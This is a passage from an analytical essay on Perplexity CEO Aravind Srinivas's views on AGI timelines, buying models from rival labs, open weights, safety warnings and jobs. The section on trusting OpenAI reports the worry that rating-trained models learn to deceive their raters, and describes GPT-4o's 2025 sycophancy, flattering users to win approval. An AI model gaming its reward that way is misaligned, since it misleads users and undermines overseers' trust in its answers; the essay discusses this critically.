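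Part of the answer comes from mathematics in 2026. A proof checker works much like the rules of Go, since it accepts or rejects a proof regardless of who wrote it, and a model can generate problems and attempts without limit. AI research has similar tests, such as whether a new training method reaches a given level of accuracy with less computing power, or whether a program runs faster. The signal that Srinivas found missing is therefore available for much of the work of building better AI, though it is scarcer for judgements such as which research direction will produce results in two years.

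By 2026 Srinivas was calling recursive self-improvement the last project in AI, presumably because a system that could do it would carry out the later projects itself. He used artificial superintelligence, or ASI, to mean an AGI that can improve itself in this way. He also expected old computer systems and regulation to slow its effects on the world, and said it was hard to predict even five years ahead.

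He is right that such bottlenecks exist. A hospital that runs on 20-year-old software can't hand its records to a new model overnight, and a bank has to satisfy its regulator first. But these obstacles affect how fast AI spreads after someone has built it. A lab can use its models to improve the next one without waiting for hospitals or banks, and it can replace its own old software whenever it likes. AGI could therefore exist inside a few companies for some time while most offices carried on much as before, so a forecast of slow economic change is compatible with almost any date for AGI.

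Other bottlenecks do affect the building of AGI. Training and running large models takes chips, electricity and data centres, which depend on factories, power grids and planning permission. The page for Anthony's Metaculus question lists grid delays, permit delays and export controls on chips among the factors that could push the date back. If Srinivas had based his argument on these bottlenecks, it would have applied to the arrival of AGI as well as to its effects.

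Other people's forecasts support his remark about five years. Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues track the length of the tasks AI can complete, measured by how long they take a skilled person. They had estimated that this length doubled every five and a half months, and in early 2026 Kokotajlo revised his figure to four. Over one year the difference is modest, with the length growing by a factor of 8 instead of about 4.5. Over five years, it grows by a factor of about 33,000 at the faster rate and about 1,900 at the slower one. A small correction to the estimated doubling time therefore changes the five-year forecast seventeenfold, even if the doubling time stays constant.

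The median forecast on Metaculus's second, harder AGI question has also been unstable. It was February 2033 in about June 2026 and November 2030 in the later listing. Metaculus forecasters also expected superintelligence to arrive 28 months after weak AGI, with a range from about eight months to almost ten years. Given this uncertainty, Srinivas's refusal to commit himself looks reasonable, but it also makes his recent statements on timing nearly impossible to prove wrong.

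### "AGI has arrived"

In September 2026, after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the company's president, Greg Brockman, spoke of "the AGI era" and said, "For me personally, I do think we're there." Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, then said that AGI had arrived. AGI Society observed that neither man gave a definition or a test. Both run companies that benefit from the belief that AGI is here. Srinivas has made no widely reported reply to either.

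By his own standards, the results are mixed. GPT-6 Astra could do about a fifth of the projects on the Remote Labor Index, so it falls well short of doing all remote work. It does better on abilities that a lone researcher would need, such as playing unfamiliar games. OpenAI also reports that it solved 97.6% of the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a collection of research-level mathematics problems. The Navier–Stokes proof comes closer to the week of research that he described to Fridman, but AGI Society notes that a more capable internal model found it, not Astra.

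## His dispute with the AI labs and his choice to build on their models

Srinivas has never planned for Perplexity to be the first to build AGI. The company buys many of its models from labs that are trying to build it, and competes with those labs for users. He has defended this arrangement since 2023, but over that time he has gone from trusting the labs' leaders to being impatient with their warnings.

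### Why Perplexity buys models

On The Cognitive Revolution in early 2023, Srinivas argued that users don't care which company's model produces an answer. Someone who asks how to file a late tax return, for example, wants a good answer quickly. He thought only investors and some job applicants cared, because they feared that a company without its own model would be easy to copy.

He said some start-ups were raising $50 million or more and committing 80% of it to cloud computing to train a model. A company with $50 million would have $10 million left for everything else. By the time it matched GPT-3, OpenAI would be selling GPT-3.5 or something newer, and the start-up would have neither a competitive model nor much of a product.

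Srinivas preferred to work on the search index, page ranking and design, which OpenAI was not building for him. He said that even a "reasonably bad" language model can write a useful answer if it is given the right paragraphs. Later in the same interview, though, he said that better models reduce the need for a great index, because they can pick out what matters from mediocre search results. He meant this as bad news for Google, but it also applies to Perplexity, because its own search work sets it apart less from the companies that sell it models as those models improve.

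He saw lowering the cost per query as the main reason to train models. If each answer takes one cent of computing, a million answers a day cost $3.65 million a year, and a billion a day cost $3.65 billion. A smaller model trained for one job can reduce that cost.

By autumn 2023 he sounded much keener on training models. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Gunning for Google with Perplexity CEO Aravind Srinivas*, he said, "I think we have to train our own models and make them good", and that he saw no other option. Labenz suggested that Perplexity planned to replace every part of the system with its own version and become self-sufficient, and Srinivas agreed. The company had 25 to 30 employees and was spending at least as much on computing as on staff.

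He also explained the economics of hosting a model. If a GPU, the type of chip that runs AI models, costs x dollars an hour, a hosting company might charge customers 2x. Perplexity could avoid that markup by hosting a model itself, but it would pay for the GPU even when nobody was asking questions. At those prices, hosting its own model would save money only if the GPU were busy more than half the time.

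Perplexity adapted other companies' models instead of training its own from scratch. Srinivas told the Lex Fridman Podcast in June 2024 that it had taken Llama 3, an open-weight model from Meta, and trained it further to summarise, cite sources and keep track of long texts. The resulting model, Sonar, was faster than the models from OpenAI and Anthropic but weaker than GPT-4o on questions that needed more reasoning. When Fridman asked whether he hoped Sonar would become the default, Srinivas said, "We don't care." Meta had paid for the expensive part of the training, and Perplexity could still buy a stronger model for hard questions.

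He gave a further reason in an April 2025 interview with the technology show TBPN. According to TBPN Digest's *Perplexity CEO Aravind Srinivas on the AI voice assistant race* (2025), he did not believe any lab would keep the best model for more than a few weeks, and he predicted that in five years consumers would neither know nor care which model their app used. If he is right, a company that spends a fortune training the best model will be at most a few weeks ahead of one that can switch models.

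The models of late 2026 differ more than Srinivas expected, at least on long tasks. Claude Fable 5.2 completes about twice as many of the Remote Labor Index's freelance projects as GPT-6 Astra. That gap is a good reason for Perplexity to stay free to switch, since it can use the better model without having trained it. But it can only buy what the labs choose to sell, and the OpenAI model that solved the Navier–Stokes problem was internal.

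Srinivas has come close to saying that Perplexity is not trying to build AGI. In early 2023 he described Microsoft as trying to take on Google, Google as trying to survive and OpenAI as trying to build AGI, and added, "These are different goals from what we have." His later remarks about training models concern cost and independence, so they don't appear to contradict this, though he hasn't said so explicitly.

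### Nineteen models in one product

Perplexity launched Computer, an agent that can work on a task in the cloud for hours or even months, in February 2026. Goldman (2026), in *After months of quiet, Perplexity’s CEO steps into the OpenClaw moment*, reported that it used 19 models and sent each part of a task to whichever did it best. She named six of them:

| Work | Model at launch | Developer |
|---|---|---|
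| Directing the other models, and coding | Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic |
| Deep research | Gemini | Google |
| Images | Nano Banana | Google |
| Video | Veo 3.1 | Google |
| Quick, light tasks | Grok | xAI |
| Recall over long texts, and wide searches | ChatGPT 5.2 | OpenAI |

Srinivas compared this to hiring a team with different strengths. "The orchestration is the product," he told Goldman. "The model is a tool." He also said that more than half of Perplexity's business users already chose several models in a single working day, which is decent evidence that they value the choice.

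But at launch, a Claude model supplied by Anthropic did the orchestration, breaking up each task and handing out the pieces. Perplexity decided which models were available, what each was for and how they connected to its search tools and the user's files. The orchestrating model is probably the hardest part to replace, and Anthropic sells its own agent, Claude Code.

### Suppliers that are also rivals

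A supplier that competes with its customer can hurt that customer without cutting off supply. Suppose a task costs a lab $1 in computing and the lab charges Perplexity $2 for it, the same markup Srinivas described in 2023. The lab could sell the finished task to the public for $1.50 and still make money. At that price, Perplexity would lose 50 cents on every task, before its other expenses.

Labs have also cut companies off from their models. In June 2025, after reports that OpenAI was about to buy the coding tool Windsurf, Anthropic cut most of Windsurf's direct access to Claude with a few days' notice. Windsurf had to find other ways to get the model its users wanted.

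Srinivas told Goldman that he wasn't worried about suppliers limiting access. He said Anthropic and Google had congratulated him on Computer, and that labs gain when their models are part of a larger workflow. If access changed, Perplexity would adapt, because "The model layer is the most competitive it's ever been." The congratulations are weak evidence of future access, since a lab can welcome a big customer and compete with it a few months later. Competition among labs protects Perplexity better. If Anthropic doubled its price, Perplexity could move work to Google or OpenAI, and Anthropic would lose the income.

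That works against a single supplier, but several of the big ones want to sell agents directly to the public. If each independently decided that its best model would earn more if kept for its own product, Perplexity would be in trouble. It could then fall back on open-weight models, which nobody can take away once it has downloaded them. These models limit what a lab can charge for ordinary work, but on the hardest tasks Perplexity would offer a weaker model than its rivals, and it relies on companies such as Meta and DeepSeek to keep releasing new ones.

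The company faced a similar problem with search, and in that case Srinivas prepared for it. In early 2023 he hoped Google would not cut off its search service, and pointed out that Bing offered one too. By the autumn he was building his own index and said Perplexity would survive if any single supplier cut it off. In August 2025 Microsoft closed Bing's search service to most outside developers. His early hope was misplaced, and the money he put into an index looks well spent.

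He has also suggested that people may eventually run models on their own devices. LatestLY, an Indian news site, reported in January 2026 that he thought users would then "own" their intelligence, and that spending up to $5 trillion on central data centres might no longer make sense. Local models would make Perplexity less dependent on the labs, because a model on the user's laptop costs the company nothing to run. They would also remove a reason to pay Perplexity, unless the user still needed its search. They would be of little use to a product like Computer, which at launch sold access to the largest models.

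### Trusting OpenAI with AGI

Srinivas at first thought highly of OpenAI, where he had worked. On The Cognitive Revolution podcast in early 2023, he said AGI made sense as a goal and that OpenAI deserved more credit than any other organisation because of its record. He said Sam Altman was probably the best chief executive in the world for the job. He would trust Altman to make the right decisions, he said, partly because he believed Altman had a stake only in OpenAI's nonprofit and not in its for-profit arm.

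A nonprofit has no shares, so the point is that Altman would not get rich from OpenAI. That removes one motive for recklessness but leaves others, such as power and reputation. The formal safeguard was the nonprofit's board, which could dismiss him. It did so in November 2023, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. Whether or not the dismissal was justified, the board could not enforce it, so trusting OpenAI with AGI came to mean trusting Altman himself.

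Labenz also asked about deception. Developers were training models to earn high ratings from people, who make predictable mistakes. A capable model might learn to give the answer people rate highest even when it is false, and nobody could look inside the model to check. Labenz worried that developers could lose control of such a system.

Srinivas answered by pointing to constitutional AI, a method that Anthropic had published a few months earlier. The developer writes a list of principles. The model drafts an answer, criticises the draft against one of the principles and rewrites it, and the developer trains the model on the rewritten answers. In a second stage, a model compares pairs of answers and picks the one that fits the principles better, and the developer uses those choices as the reward for further training. Srinivas expected people to agree on the principles and leave nearly everything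 else to the machines. He thought this was more likely than corrupt people seizing control of a system and producing a misaligned AGI that takes over the world.

His answer missed part of the question. Labenz's scenario could happen without corrupt people, as long as the judge makes mistakes and a model learns to exploit them. Replacing the human judge with a model changes which mistakes can be exploited. It may help, because a model can check far more answers than people can, and more consistently. But if the judge has the same blind spots as the model it is judging, it will miss the errors they cause. Labenz compared this to the mortgage securities of the 2000s, which bankers believed had spread the risk safely.

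A mild example of Labenz's basic worry soon appeared. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because the model had started flattering people and agreeing with almost anything. OpenAI traced the fault partly to a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The model had learned to win approval from the people rating it at the expense of the truth, though this was far less serious than a takeover.

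### Who can afford the answer

By June 2024 Srinivas was more worried about money. On the Lex Fridman Podcast, he said that if an AI had come up with the transformer in 2016, the answer would have been worth a trillion dollars, so paying $100 million for the research would have been a bargain. But few besides some rich individuals, well-funded companies and governments could pay that much. At $2 an hour per GPU, $100 million would pay for about 300,000 GPUs for a week.

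He therefore called the debate about dangerous weights, a model's trained parameters, "really flawed". Many people who worry about catastrophe want developers to guard the weights closely, because anyone with a copy can run the model, train away its safeguards and pass it on, and the developer can't get it back. Srinivas thought the important questions were what people used AI for and who could afford the computing power. When Fridman asked who would control that computing power, Srinivas changed the question to who could pay for it, since the controller might just be a cloud provider.

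Srinivas was right that weights alone would not let a poor person run a $100 million job. But some harmful uses need far less computing. A criminal who wants help breaking into a hospital's network might need only a few hours on rented GPUs, and then getting the weights is the main obstacle. Someone with $100 million to spend on computing also needs weights, and so still depends on a lab that keeps its best model to itself. Srinivas's worry about concentrated power is therefore also a reason to care who holds the weights. Perplexity had an interest in the question too, since its Sonar model existed only because Meta had released Llama's weights.

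The price of any given job will probably fall as chips and software improve. If it fell by a factor of ten every two years, the $100 million job of 2024 would cost $1 million by 2028, which many universities could pay. The richest buyers could by then afford jobs a hundred times larger. That would matter if the first to get an answer kept most of its value, as a company might with a patented drug, but not if everyone soon benefited, as they did when Google published the transformer.

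The AI he hopes to see on personal devices would do little to solve this problem, because a single GPU would need about 5,700 years to do the $100 million job. Local models could let people answer everyday questions without relying on the labs, but the questions he cared about most could still be answerable only by those with data centres.

### "One consistent position"

In 2026 Srinivas objected to AI leaders who warn of extinction or mass unemployment while building ever larger data centres. "You have to have one consistent position," he said. Altman, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind have all kept building more powerful models since signing a one-sentence statement in May 2023 that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. In 2025 Amodei also warned that AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs within five years.

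The objection assumes that people who believed such warnings would stop. Since the leaders don't stop, either they don't believe what they say or they are doing something they think is terribly dangerous. That is a reason to give their word less weight, especially since a warning about a product's immense power can also impress investors. But their conduct doesn't show whether the warning is true.

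The labs also explain why they build the technology they warn about. OpenAI's Charter states that the company must be at the cutting edge of AI to influence how AGI affects society, and that advocacy alone would not be enough. Anthropic argues that powerful AI is coming anyway, so it is better to have developers who care about safety at the front. Someone who believes this can warn about AI and build it without contradicting themselves.

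Joining the race could still be a bad bet. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 10% if a careful lab reaches AGI first and 20% if a careless one does. If no careful lab takes part, the risk is 20%. If one joins and has an even chance of winning, the risk falls to 15%. But another competitor speeds up the race, leaving everyone less time for safety work. If that raises both risks by half, to 15% and 30%, the overall risk is 22.5%, higher than if the careful lab had stayed out. These numbers are invented to illustrate that the labs' case depends on how much they speed up the race, which is hard to measure and which they have strong reason to underestimate.

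In early 2023, Srinivas made much the same case as the labs, treating worry about AGI as a reason to build it. "Whoever is concerned about it should earn the right to control it too," he told The Cognitive Revolution, adding that Elon Musk would have no say if he only complained. Altman was already building AGI while warning about it. That same week he had published *Planning for AGI and beyond*, in which he wrote that OpenAI would act as if the risks of AGI were existential. But in 2026, Srinivas called this combination of worrying and building inconsistent. He may now think that leaders who want to build should simply stop frightening people.

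Other critics see the same gap between what the AI labs say and what they do, and want the labs to act differently. In March 2023 Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, signed an open letter calling on labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. In October 2026 he published *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, in which he urged safety-minded staff to quit. Bengio does not sell frontier models, so the charge of hypocrisy does not apply to him. Srinivas would need an argument about the risk itself, and the one he gave in 2023 was constitutional AI.

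Srinivas's decision to buy from the AI labs is consistent with his beliefs, since he thinks an AI takeover is unlikely and sees no harm in paying them. If he is wrong, his payments are helping to fund the development of dangerous AI.

### Work after AGI

Srinivas disagrees with the labs' leaders more about whether job losses are bad than about whether they will happen. In early 2023 he hoped AGI would free people from work and make every day feel like a weekend. But he feared that inequality would grow in the short term, as small companies hired only the best engineers and left many others without work. He thought everyone could have a basic income in the long run, once nobody's work was needed.

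By 2026 Srinivas objected to paying people to sit at home. He said on the All-In podcast that most people don't enjoy their jobs, and that those who lose them can instead learn to use AI and start a "mini business" (Rogelberg, 2026, *Perplexity CEO says AI layoffs aren't so bad*). He called this a "glorious future" and thought it worth some temporary job losses.

The two views are consistent if he expects people to run small businesses during the transition and receive a basic income once AI can do everything. Otherwise the second view undermines the first. People who live every day like a weekend still have to pay rent, and if their labour is worth nothing, the money has to come from the state or from something they own.

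Small businesses could provide some of it. Rogelberg describes TurboAI, a maker of study tools that two students started with less than $300. It earns $1 million a month with 13 employees, and its co-founder thinks it would have needed more than 100 a few years earlier. That is good for the founders, but it would now take nearly eight such companies to employ 100 people. Each would also need its own customers, and most people who lose a job don't have a product to sell and need to protect their savings.

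Srinivas also said that Perplexity wants to help businesses "run as autonomously as possible". The closer Perplexity gets to that goal, the less an owner has to contribute, and the easier it is for a customer to ask an agent for the same service directly. A former office worker who runs a mini business would then be competing with the same software that replaced them in their office job.
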